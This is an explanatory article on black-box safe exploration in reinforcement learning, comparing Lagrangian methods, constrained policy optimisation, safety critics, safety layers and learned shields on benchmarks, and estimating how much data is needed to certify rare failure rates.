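# Black-box safe exploration in reinforcement learning: data requirements and the obstacles to deployment

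## What is safe exploration, and what makes a method black-box?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a program learn by trial and error while every version of its behaviour, including the earliest, stays within stated safety limits. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, observes the results and shifts towards the actions that worked well. Some of the actions it tries will be bad. In a video game a bad action loses points, but on a physical robot or in an industrial plant it can break equipment or injure someone, long before there is a finished system to test.

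### A robot and a stairwell

Suppose a wheeled robot has to learn to cross a room to a door on the far side, and there is a stairwell with no railing in the middle of the floor. The robot's *state* is its position, heading and speed at a given moment. In each state it picks an *action*, such as turning left or speeding up. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, and learning means changing that rule. An *episode* is one run, from the starting point until the robot reaches the door, falls or runs out of time. The designer supplies two signals. The *reward* measures progress on the task, say 1 for reaching the door minus a little for every second taken. The *cost* marks harm, and is 1 if the robot falls down the stairs and 0 otherwise.

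Nobody tells the robot which route is best, so it has to try several. A common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random action on a small fraction of steps. A random turn that is harmless on the open floor can destroy the robot beside the stairwell. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that such methods do nothing to avoid dangerous situations. They added that more sophisticated strategies, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could do more damage than random actions, because a robot that consistently follows a bad plan carries it further.

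*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test worlds laid out on a grid, includes a similar example. A robot on an island must reach a goal square, and it breaks if it enters the water.

### Rewards, costs and a budget

The obvious way to discourage falls is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but the designer must set the penalty before training, without knowing how likely a fall is. Suppose the short route beside the stairwell earns 1 when it succeeds, and a detour along the wall always earns 0.8. If the short route ends in a fall one time in a hundred, its expected reward is 0.99 minus a hundredth of the penalty, so the detour is better only when the penalty exceeds 19. If falls happen one time in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 199.

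Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to penalties on this ground. No designer can check in advance which penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want; too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. They propose that the field standardise instead on the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that Altman developed in the 1990s. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state depends, apart from chance, only on the present state and action. The constrained version keeps cost apart from reward and sets a budget for it:

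$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $J_r(\pi)$ is its average total reward per episode, $J_c(\pi)$ is its average total cost per episode, and $d$ is the cost budget. In the stairwell room, a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, so $J_c(\pi)$ is the probability of a fall. Setting $d = 0.001$ allows at most one fall per thousand episodes on average. A safety engineer can argue about that number without knowing anything about the reward.

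Both averages depend on how the real room behaves. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by including the unknown dynamics, the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, in the objective. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics cannot calculate $J_c$ for a policy it has never run, so it has to estimate $J_c$ from trials or from something it already knows.

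A policy can also meet a limit on average cost even if some episodes are very costly. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) objected that the threshold for such constraints is awkward to choose and that the constraints do not rule out fatal consequences in the short term. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, which limit the probability that total cost passes some level, limit the average cost of the worst fraction of episodes, or set a separate limit for each state. Most work on safe exploration still starts from the limit on average cost.

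### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

Read literally, the CMDP objective applies only to the final policy. A robot could fall five thousand times during training and still satisfy it by eventually settling on the route along the wall. According to Vignola and colleagues, many CMDP algorithms are safe once learning has converged but may break the limit before then.

Safe exploration demands more. If training passes through the policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2$ and so on, then every one of them must meet the limit:

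$$J_c(\pi_n) \le d \quad \text{for every } n$$

Researchers disagree about whether the initial policy, $\pi_0$, must be safe. Vignola and colleagues include it, so their agent must be safe from its first episode, which requires some prior knowledge. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, exempt $\pi_0$ because they assume no prior knowledge of the environment. The exemption is substantial, because their method, SPICE, begins with a random policy and no protection. Under their definition, a stairwell robot could fall in every episode of that opening round. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, sets a looser standard, under which an agent should respect safety requirements as far as possible while it gathers data. It treats some violations as inevitable without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior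 knowledge.

Methods described as safe exploration also limit harm in different units, so they can permit very different amounts of it. Vignola and colleagues cap the expected cost of a whole episode, whereas Anderson and colleagues cap the probability that a state the policy visits is unsafe. If an unsafe state does not end the episode, a 1 per cent cap on that probability would still permit an average of two unsafe states in an episode of 200 steps.

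A limit on each policy also does not limit the total number of falls across training. With $d = 0.001$ and 50,000 training episodes, a robot that always obeys the rule may still be expected to fall up to fifty times.

Ray and colleagues therefore measure safety during training separately from the final result. Alongside the average reward and average cost per episode, they compute a *cost rate*, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. They ran their tests in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robots that must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching the wrong things. Two of the algorithms they tested, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, adjust a penalty automatically during training. Ray and colleagues scored both against PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which ignored cost in these tests. Averaged over eighteen environments,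 TRPO-Lagrangian finished closer to the budget, with 1.8 per cent of PPO's overshoot against 2.6 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. Yet it had the higher cost rate over training, at 26.5 per cent of PPO's against 24.5 per cent. These differences are small and rest on three runs per environment, so they are not a sound basis for choosing an algorithm, but they illustrate why a good final policy is poor evidence that training was safe.

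### Bumps, catastrophes and the number of trials

A cost of 1 can stand for very different events. In the Safety Gym tests just described, a robot incurred that cost either for rolling over a marked patch of floor or for touching a fragile vase. Both are mild violations, and an agent can commit many of them and keep learning. Falling down a stairwell is more serious because it may wreck the robot and whatever is at the bottom. *Catastrophe* here means a violation so severe or irreversible that even one during training is unacceptable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the possibility of rare, catastrophic violations as one reason why safety is more than another term in the reward.

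Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, express the difference with a failure budget, a whole number of failures after which the learning process has failed. If a failure is only a crashed simulation, the budget can be fairly large. In much of the work they review, the budget is zero.

Violations also differ in how much information they provide. Kim and colleagues note that a failed experiment sometimes reveals only that it crossed the limit, not by how much. A graded signal provides far more information. The island robot in *AI Safety Gridworlds* receives its distance from the nearest water at every step, so it can learn about the danger before it enters the water. A stairwell robot whose only cost signal is the fall itself receives a cost of zero at every step until it falls.

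The number of violations is also separate from the number of *samples*, where a sample is one action and its outcome. One robot might fall three times in a million steps, while another falls three hundred times in ten thousand. Sample efficiency, meaning how few samples a method needs to reach a given level of performance, therefore doesn't by itself show how many violations occur. Vignola and colleagues treat sample efficiency and safety as separate barriers to training agents in the real world.

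*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) includes a small experiment that shows how the two counts can differ. The agent could take four paths: an unsafe one, a high-reward one where it learned about safety slowly, a low-reward one where it learned faster, and a safe dead end with no reward. PPO took many unsafe actions. SABRE, the method being tested, reached a similar return and took none. But SABRE started with a policy that led to the safe dead end, and it could ask a labelling oracle whether an action was safe. In the stairwell room, this oracle would be a person who already knows about stairs. SABRE consulted the oracle for only about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it met.

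### Three uses of "black-box"

Engineers call something a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not its workings. Researchers in safe learning use the term loosely, and may apply it to the environment, the safety judgement or the problem given to an optimiser.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) applies the term "black-box" to the environment, because the agent has no model beforehand of how the robot moves. A safety layer uses data to work out which states the robot could reach, and adjusts the plan if any of them would mean a collision. An engineer could inspect every step of that calculation.

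People also call neural networks black boxes because it is hard to tell from their internal numbers why they produce a particular output. A network that uses a camera image and a proposed action to predict the chance of a fall would be a black box in this sense even if engineers had trained it on an exact blueprint of the room.

In optimisation, finally, "black-box" describes a problem in which the algorithm submits a candidate, receives a score that may be noisy, and submits another. The candidate might be an entire policy, and the algorithm need not look at the individual states and actions within an episode. Kim and colleagues define black-box problems as those with no explicit mathematical model of the safety constraints, so a constraint's value is known only after an evaluation. They focus mostly on problems where each evaluation takes substantial resources, so the experimenter can run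 only between ten and a few thousand.

From here on, a *black-box method* is one that starts without a trusted model of the environment and judges safety from observed outcomes. This is closest to the sense in which the environment is the black box. Many such methods use neural networks, for instance in a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the chance of a future violation from a state and an action. A method that instead keeps a table of fall rates, filled in from experience, is also black-box, but one that trains a network on a trusted model of the environment is not.

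The definition is still ambiguous, because an agent can lack knowledge of how the system moves or of which states are unsafe. A robot may have a map with the stairwell marked as dangerous but not know how far it skids on a polished floor. Or it may know its braking distance but not that the stairwell is dangerous. SPICE addresses the first case: it learns how the system moves from data, but its designers specify the safe region in advance as a set of linear inequalities. Many of the problems in Kim and colleagues' survey involve the second case, where the safety function or its threshold is unknown. A robot that is given the safe region never needs to fall to learn that falling is bad, and a comparison of failure counts that ignores this advantage will make it look better than it is.

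### The claim about data

The suspicion that an agent must encounter danger to learn about it predates current neural methods. García and Fernández defined safe reinforcement learning broadly, as learning in problems where it is important to respect safety constraints during learning, deployment or both. They divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. They stated that an agent exploring at random, with no outside knowledge, has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. They also noted that one early approach, which learned the probability of ending in an error state, had to visit such states repeatedly to estimate it. They gave helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies as examples of error states.

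A year later, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five practical problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Their running example was a cleaning robot, which may experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They were less pessimistic than García and Fernández in one respect, because they thought a very small amount of prior knowledge is often enough to predict which actions are dangerous. For example, a person who wants to learn about tigers knows that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. They also observed that real projects often avoid the problem by hard-coding a rule. A programmer could, for instance, forbid the stairwell robot to come within a metre of the edge. That works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list everything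 that might go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

Learned safety predictors are attractive because nobody has to write the list. But Anderson and colleagues say that neural predictors of safety can require "numerous potentially-unsafe environment interactions" for training, and suffer from approximation errors even then. A potentially unsafe interaction is one that the agent undertakes before its predictor can tell whether harm will follow, and most of them may end well. Later in the paper, they make the narrower and harsher claim that methods relying on a learned critic have to collect data from several trajectories that are actually unsafe. When such a failure would be catastrophic, even a few are enough to make the method unusable.

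Anderson and colleagues were also arguing for a competing method, SPICE. In their experiments, SPICE incurred far fewer violations on average than a version built around a learned critic, but more on three of the ten benchmarks. So the claim to be tested is that black-box safety predictors need many potentially unsafe interactions, some of them real violations, before anyone can rely on their predictions.

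## How do black-box methods learn which actions are unsafe?

Black-box methods learn from a log in which the agent records the state, action, reward, cost and next state at each step. The learning algorithm periodically makes updates from this log, in a way that depends on the method. A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty for harm, while constrained policy optimisation limits how far each update can change the policy. A safety critic predicts which actions lead to failure, and a safety layer or shield replaces a dangerous action before the agent carries it out.

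### Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods spare the designer from guessing the penalty for falls, because the algorithm adjusts it during training. They combine reward and cost in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda \,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number $\lambda$, called the multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm holds it fixed while it improves the policy on a batch of episodes, then updates it:

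$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{J}_c$ is the average cost per episode in the latest batch, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the stairwell robot has a budget of $d = 0.001$ and runs batches of 100 episodes. A batch with one fall gives $\hat{J}_c = 0.01$, ten times the budget, and raises $\lambda$ by $0.009\eta$. A batch without a fall lowers it by $0.001\eta$.

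The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded its cost limit, because $\hat{J}_c$ counts only falls that have already happened. It also raises the penalty on all cost equally, so it doesn't show where the danger is, and the policy update has to infer from the log which actions caused the falls.

The delay can be long. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) ran two Lagrangian algorithms with a multiplier that started at 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and batches of 20,000 steps. They used Adam, an optimiser that changes a number by roughly the learning rate at each update, however large the error. In the stairwell room, the short route has a 1 per cent chance of a fall and remains more attractive than the detour until the penalty passes 19. With these settings and one update per batch, the multiplier would need about 540 updates, or nearly 11 million steps, to reach that level.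 If an episode lasts 200 steps, the robot would fall about 540 times in that period. The settings were not tuned for this example, and a higher learning rate would shorten the delay.

However, a higher rate can make the multiplier overshoot. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as measured cost exceeds the budget, even if the policy is already improving, so it can end up high enough to make the agent too cautious. It then drifts down until the agent starts taking risks again. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed this oscillation in PPO-Lagrangian, which spent more of its training both far above and far below the cost limit than constrained policy optimisation did. They found that a PID controller reduced the time spent far above the limit. The ordinary update only adds up past errors, while a PID controller also reacts to the current error and its trend.

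If the cost budget is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because measured cost is never below zero. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A small value permits unsafe behaviour, while a large one can leave the agent permanently over-cautious.

A Lagrangian method has no separate predictor whose readiness can be timed, so the best available measure of its learning is how long its violations take to decline. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated driving tasks in which a Lagrangian agent received a cost only when it crashed. The agent's crash rate fell somewhat over about 2,000 episodes, mostly towards the end.

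### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to check a new policy against the budget before the agent runs it. It extends trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, write the CPO update as follows, shown here for a single cost:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr]$$

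$$\text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta, \qquad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\bigr] \le d$$

The reward advantage $A_r$ measures how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average behaviour in the same state, and $A_c$ does the same for cost. The averages are over states that the old policy visited and actions that the new policy would choose there. The last constraint therefore adds the old policy's measured cost to an estimate of how much the new policy would change it. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later events less weight.

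When the budget is small, the algorithm has to estimate cost advantages very accurately. If the old policy's measured cost is 0.0008, the budget is 0.001 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the average cost advantage must not exceed two millionths. But the algorithm has to estimate the advantages from a finite batch that may contain no falls.

The other constraint keeps the new policy close to the old one. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two policies differ in the probabilities they assign to actions. A stairwell robot that has always driven along the wall has no data from the middle of the room, so its cost estimate would be unreliable if its route changed a lot. The limit $\delta$ on this divergence keeps the new policy in states where the old data is still informative.

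If no nearby policy satisfies the cost constraint, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step in the direction that reduces cost fastest. Wagner and colleagues constructed a small example to show what can go wrong. At the first state, one action leads to a second state, where the agent can collect a reward safely or take a risky action that may incur a cost. The best policy enters the second state and chooses the safe action there. But an agent that sometimes takes the risky action can also lower its cost by entering the second state less often. Under CPO, the agent learns to avoid the second state even though it could have learned to act safely there, and its probability of entering never rises above the initial value.

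The same pattern appeared in the simulated robots. In a task that rewards driving round a circle, the robots trained with CPO moved back and forth near the centre. They rarely crossed the boundary but earned little reward.

Zhao and colleagues note that CPO has a theoretical bound on how far an update can exceed the cost limit. But the practical algorithm only approximates the exact problem, and Ji and colleagues warn that the approximations sometimes produce bad updates. CPO also needs fresh data from each new policy. In Wagner and colleagues' tests, it used 20,000 steps for each of 1,000 updates. By the end of training, it still averaged a cost of 9.3 per episode on a navigation task with a cost limit of zero.

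### Safety critics

Lagrangian methods and CPO change the policy between batches, but neither checks an individual action before the robot takes it. A safety critic, written $Q_c(s,a)$, makes that possible. It predicts the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the current policy from then on, using a recursion:

$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,c + (1-c)\,\gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\,\bigr]$$

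If the action immediately causes a failure, $c$ is 1, the episode ends and the estimate is 1. Otherwise, $c$ is 0 and the estimate is the predicted risk of the next action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the estimate is a discounted probability of failure, in which later failures count for less.

Suppose the stairwell robot drives straight at the edge and falls, and its log contains forward moves from three metres, two metres and one metre away. Let its policy drive forward half the time and turn away the other half, let the critic rate turning as harmless, and let $\gamma$ be 0.99. Each pass through the log recalculates the risk from the previous estimates:

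| Driving forward from | Before the fall | After pass 1 | After pass 2 | After pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 metres | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 3 metres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 |

The robot has now learned to recognise danger at three distances from a fall after falling only once. A neural network changes its estimates more gradually, and each change also affects its estimates for similar states, but information still passes from later states to earlier ones.

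The log still limits what the critic can infer. If the floor is so slippery that turning away at one metre is too late, the true discounted risk of driving forward from two metres is 0.99, but the critic continues to estimate 0.495 because the robot has never tried that turn. The problem is worse before the first fall, when every recorded cost is zero and a critic that predicts no danger anywhere fits the log perfectly.

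Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to make the critic err on the side of caution. Their method needs only a signal that a catastrophic failure has occurred. The critic is trained to minimise this expression:

$$\alpha\Bigl(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\,[Q_c(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[Q_c(s,a)]\Bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\bigl(Q_c(s,a) - y\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

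$D$ is the stored log, and $y$ is the right-hand side of the recursion, calculated with the previous version of the critic. The squared term fits the critic to recorded outcomes. The first term raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would choose, and the second lowers it for actions already in the log. The critic therefore predicts a higher risk for actions that the policy favours but has rarely tried than it would if it were fitted to the data alone. The weight $\alpha$ controls the strength of this effect.

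When the agent acts, it draws candidate actions from its policy and compares their predicted risk with a threshold. In practice it draws a hundred and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if none of them passes. The threshold itself depends on recent failures:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(d - \hat{J}_c)$$

Here $d$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat{J}_c$ is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 5 per cent and a recent failure rate of 3 per cent, the threshold is 0.0002. If the recent rate exceeds the limit, the threshold becomes negative and no estimated probability can pass. This part of the method therefore becomes stricter after failures, much as a Lagrangian multiplier does.

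Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability of each new policy, but common settings make it very loose. One term in the bound is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\;\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. Wagner and colleagues ran CPO with $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and at those values the term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. It passes 1, the highest possible probability, once $\epsilon_C$ exceeds roughly 0.0007. The critic's deliberate overestimate tightens the bound, but only a large overestimate would offset a term of that size.

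They write that an agent trained purely online, with only a yes-or-no failure signal, "must fail a few times during training", however cautious it is. In five simulated robot domains, they report, their method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. This relative figure does not show how many failures the critic needed before its warnings became useful.

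Bethell and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in their driving tasks, where the conservative critic reduced crashes by only a small fraction. They attribute this to the scarcity of failure data. However, they were testing a method that competes with the critic, and they had attached the critic to a different learning algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). Their result is evidence that the critic's benefit depends on the task and the learning algorithm, but it doesn't refute the original experiments.

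*Recovery RL* (2020) uses previously collected data to train the critic on where violations occur before the agent starts its task. It then trains two policies. The task policy only maximizes reward, while the recovery policy takes over when the critic predicts a likely violation and steers the agent back to safety. This separation avoids a weakness of the Lagrangian approach, in which one policy has to balance reward against a changing penalty.

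*Recovery RL* tested its method against five earlier ones in six simulated domains, and also on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Its ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. These figures cover only the agent's own training, so they don't show who bore the consequences of violations in the data collected earlier.

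### Safety layers

A safety layer sits between the policy and the robot's motors. The policy proposes an action, and the layer changes it as little as possible to keep predicted cost within a limit. Zhao and colleagues give the calculation as:

$$a^{safe} = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert a - a^{proposed}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s)^\top a + c_{now} \le d$$

$c_{now}$ is the current cost, and $g(s)$ is a learned estimate of how the cost changes with the action. Suppose the stairwell robot has a sensor that measures how close it is to the edge on a scale from 0 to 1. The reading is 0.6, the limit is 0.8, and the layer has learned that each unit of forward speed adds 0.5. If the policy proposes a speed of 1, the predicted reading is 1.1, so the layer cuts the speed to 0.4.

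That correction depends on a graded cost. If the only signal is the fall itself, the layer can't learn a slope from the data collected during a safe approach. The straight-line approximation can also fail. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it worked well for a simulated drone and a three-joint arm but failed on a four-legged robot whose movements relate to cost less regularly.

The unrolling safety layer, a related method, drops the straight-line assumption. It learns a cost critic and repeatedly nudges the proposed action in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate.

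Zhao and colleagues gave both layers a warm-up of one third of all training epochs. During the warm-up, the robot learned with ordinary TRPO, which ignores cost, and the algorithm used the resulting data to train the safety predictor. The robot had no protection during this period, so it committed the violations that an agent trained only to maximize reward would commit.

### Learned shields and ADVICE

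A shield can also block an action and choose another. The simplest learned version keeps a list of actions that ended badly and forbids anything close to them. Bethell and colleagues tested one that compared rounded sensor readings and actions with stored failures, and it never intervened during training. Their simplest task has 32 sensor readings between 0 and 1. Rounding each to one decimal place leaves about $10^{33}$ combinations, so the robot almost never encounters the same combination twice.

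ADVICE tries to recognise failures that are similar but not identical. It begins with 1,000 episodes in which the agent learns without protection. The algorithm labels a state-action pair unsafe if the next state is a crash, and safe if it is the first step of an episode or leads directly to an accepting state, such as the goal. It marks all other pairs inconclusive and leaves them out.

A neural network called a contrastive autoencoder then compresses each labelled pair into a short list of numbers, $z$. Part of its training compares two pairs at a time:

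$$\ell = y\,\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert + (1-y)\,\max\bigl(0,\; m - \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert\bigr)$$

The network is trained to place two pairs close together if they have the same label ($y = 1$) and at least a distance $m$ apart if one is safe and the other unsafe ($y = 0$). It is also trained to reconstruct the original readings, which helps limit how much information it discards.

Once the shield is active, it compresses each proposed action together with the current state and finds the five nearest labelled examples. By default, the action passes if at least four of these are safe. If it fails, the shield tests a grid of alternatives and chooses the passing one with the highest expected reward. If none passes, the shield offers no protection and lets the original action go ahead.

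The number of safe neighbours required can vary between three and five. The shield becomes stricter when the crash rate over the last three episodes is more than one standard deviation above the rate over the last 25. For example, if 5 of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash, the shield becomes stricter only if at least two of the last three did.

ADVICE uses less information from each crash than a safety critic does. It labels only the final step unsafe and treats the earlier steps as inconclusive. In the stairwell room, it would label only the last forward move unsafe. If the robot needs two metres to stop, the shield can help in time only if the network happens to represent the earlier moves as similar to the last one.

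In the thousand episodes after activation, ADVICE had about half as many crashes as the competing methods. This comparison favours ADVICE because it leaves out the unprotected phase. However, Bethell and colleagues say that ADVICE ended with fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, which had applied its penalty from the first episode. The shield did not bring crashes close to zero. When they varied the adjustment windows on a task with randomly placed obstacles, it averaged between 50 and 58 crashes over 1,000 episodes.

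The ADVICE paper also varied the length of the unprotected phase. A shorter phase led to fewer early crashes but a weaker shield afterwards. The paper reports that ADVICE becomes useful after 500 to 1,000 episodes, compared with roughly 10,000 for an earlier learned shield. An episode in its goal tasks can last 1,000 steps, so the default unprotected phase may take up to a million steps.

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) describes a shield with a much shorter unprotected phase than ADVICE's. The shield uses a learned model of the environment to predict a few steps ahead, and in one environment it switched on after only 60 episodes. In a separate grid world, the trained agent committed one seventh as many violations as an unshielded one. The tasks are too different to compare the two methods directly, but the length of the unprotected phase clearly varies.

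### Results on shared benchmarks

Researchers tend to test their own method on tasks that suit it, so they also compare algorithms on shared test suites. Safety Gym, the 2019 suite that Ray and colleagues used, had three robots and three tasks. The software it relied on lost support after 2021.

Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium as the successor to Safety Gym, together with a library of 16 algorithms. They tested single robots on 20 navigation tasks and 6 velocity tasks, in which a robot earns more reward by moving faster but must respect a speed limit. The cost limit was 25 per episode. On the velocity tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98 per cent relative to PPO, which ignores cost, but earned 45 per cent less reward. The navigation tasks were harder, and PPO-Lagrangian finished within the limit on 14 of them and CPO on 8.

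On several of the tasks where PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit, it earned almost no reward, so some of its safety came from failing to do the task. Those figures therefore do not show that it is the better algorithm in general. A limit of 25 is also generous. If each unit of cost marks one unsafe step, an agent can take 25 unsafe steps in every episode and still meet the limit.

Zhao and colleagues compared seven safe-learning algorithms with ordinary TRPO in GUARD, a benchmark with 72 combinations of robot, task and hazard. They set the target cost to zero, but CPO and the Lagrangian methods still struggled to eliminate violations. Ordinary TRPO incurred much higher costs among ghosts, which are hazards that move towards the robot, than among fixed hazards.

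Safety layers rank inconsistently in GUARD. In the overview, Zhao and colleagues say that the layers reduce cost better than CPO and Lagrangian methods. But in four test suites chosen for closer comparison, Lagrangian methods were safest, followed by CPO-based methods and then the layers. The choice of robot probably explains much of the difference. The layers did well on simpler robots and badly on complex ones, which an overall average would hide.

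Wagner and colleagues also required zero cost. Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, drops CPO's separate recovery step. Each update must achieve only a fraction (75 per cent in the main tests) of the largest cost reduction available near the current policy, which leaves room to improve the reward. They compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, training each for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives final results for five of the algorithms on Point Goal, where a small robot must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards and fragile vases. CUP, like CPO, corrects policy updates that would break the cost limit.

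| Algorithm | Reward per episode | Cost per episode | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 15% |

CPO was the safest of the five, but it earned negative reward, so it made no useful progress. CUP earned the most reward but violated the limit in most episodes. SB-TRPO balanced reward and safety better, though about one episode in three still contained a violation. The speed-limit task for a one-legged robot was far easier, and both SB-TRPO and CPO completed essentially every episode safely while earning substantial reward. Wagner and colleagues attribute some of the remaining difficulty on hard tasks to sparse cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect all the algorithms.

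CPO's final cost per episode gives a rough estimate of its unsafe steps during training. An episode of this task lasts 1,000 steps, so a full training run of 20 million steps contains 20,000 episodes. If every episode had CPO's final cost of 9.3, and each unit of cost marked one unsafe step, CPO would take about 186,000 unsafe steps over the run. The same calculation gives 360,000 for SB-TRPO and 840,000 for PPO-Lagrangian.

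These are estimates, since touching two hazards at once may count twice, and the rate earlier in training may have differed from the final rate. The true totals are probably higher, because the early policies had not learned to reduce cost. Wagner and colleagues did not try to limit violations during training. They assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they evaluate only the final policy.

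## Why does a rare violation take so much data to learn from?

The simulated robots in those benchmarks broke their limits so often that their logs contained plenty of violations to learn from. A well-trained stairwell robot might fall only once in 100,000 episodes. That rate is still too high for real use, because a fleet of a thousand robots, each crossing the room a hundred times a day, would average one fall a day. But a learning algorithm could train on tens of thousands of the robot's episodes that include no falls.

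### Counting clean episodes

Let $p$ be the probability of a fall in one episode, and suppose the policy stays fixed and the episodes are independent. The probability of $n$ episodes without a fall is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below $p$, an engineer needs a clean run so long that a robot with a rate of $p$ would achieve it at most one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

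The approximation works because $\ln 20$ is very close to 3 and $-\ln(1-p)$ is close to $p$ when $p$ is small. For $p = 0.00001$, the engineer needs about 300,000 clean episodes. If each crossing takes a minute, the robot must drive day and night for 208 days. A shorter test can be misleading, since a robot with exactly this fall rate has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100,000 episodes without falling. A single fall raises the requirement to about 474,000 episodes. The count applies to only one policy, so it must restart after any update that changes the robot's behaviour.

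Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company that thinks the harm of one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should deploy the car only if its accident rate is below one per 100 million miles. They estimate that testing this would take at least 100 million miles. For 95 per cent confidence, the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

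A clean run only puts an upper limit on the rate. Measuring the rate takes much more data, because the engineer has to observe enough falls to average over. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of samples $N$ needed for a relative error of $\epsilon$:

$$N > \frac{1-p}{p\,\epsilon^2}$$

For the stairwell robot, a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 10 million episodes, with roughly 100 falls among them. Corso and colleagues note that failure probabilities in safety-critical systems can be as low as one in a billion. At that rate, the same precision would take 100 billion samples.

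### From one rate to a boundary

A safety critic or a shield has to learn the safety boundary, which separates situations where the robot can still avoid a fall from those where it cannot. This boundary depends on the robot's speed, heading and distance from the edge, and on the condition of the floor. A fall caused by skidding on a wet patch therefore provides little information about the danger of reversing towards the stairs.

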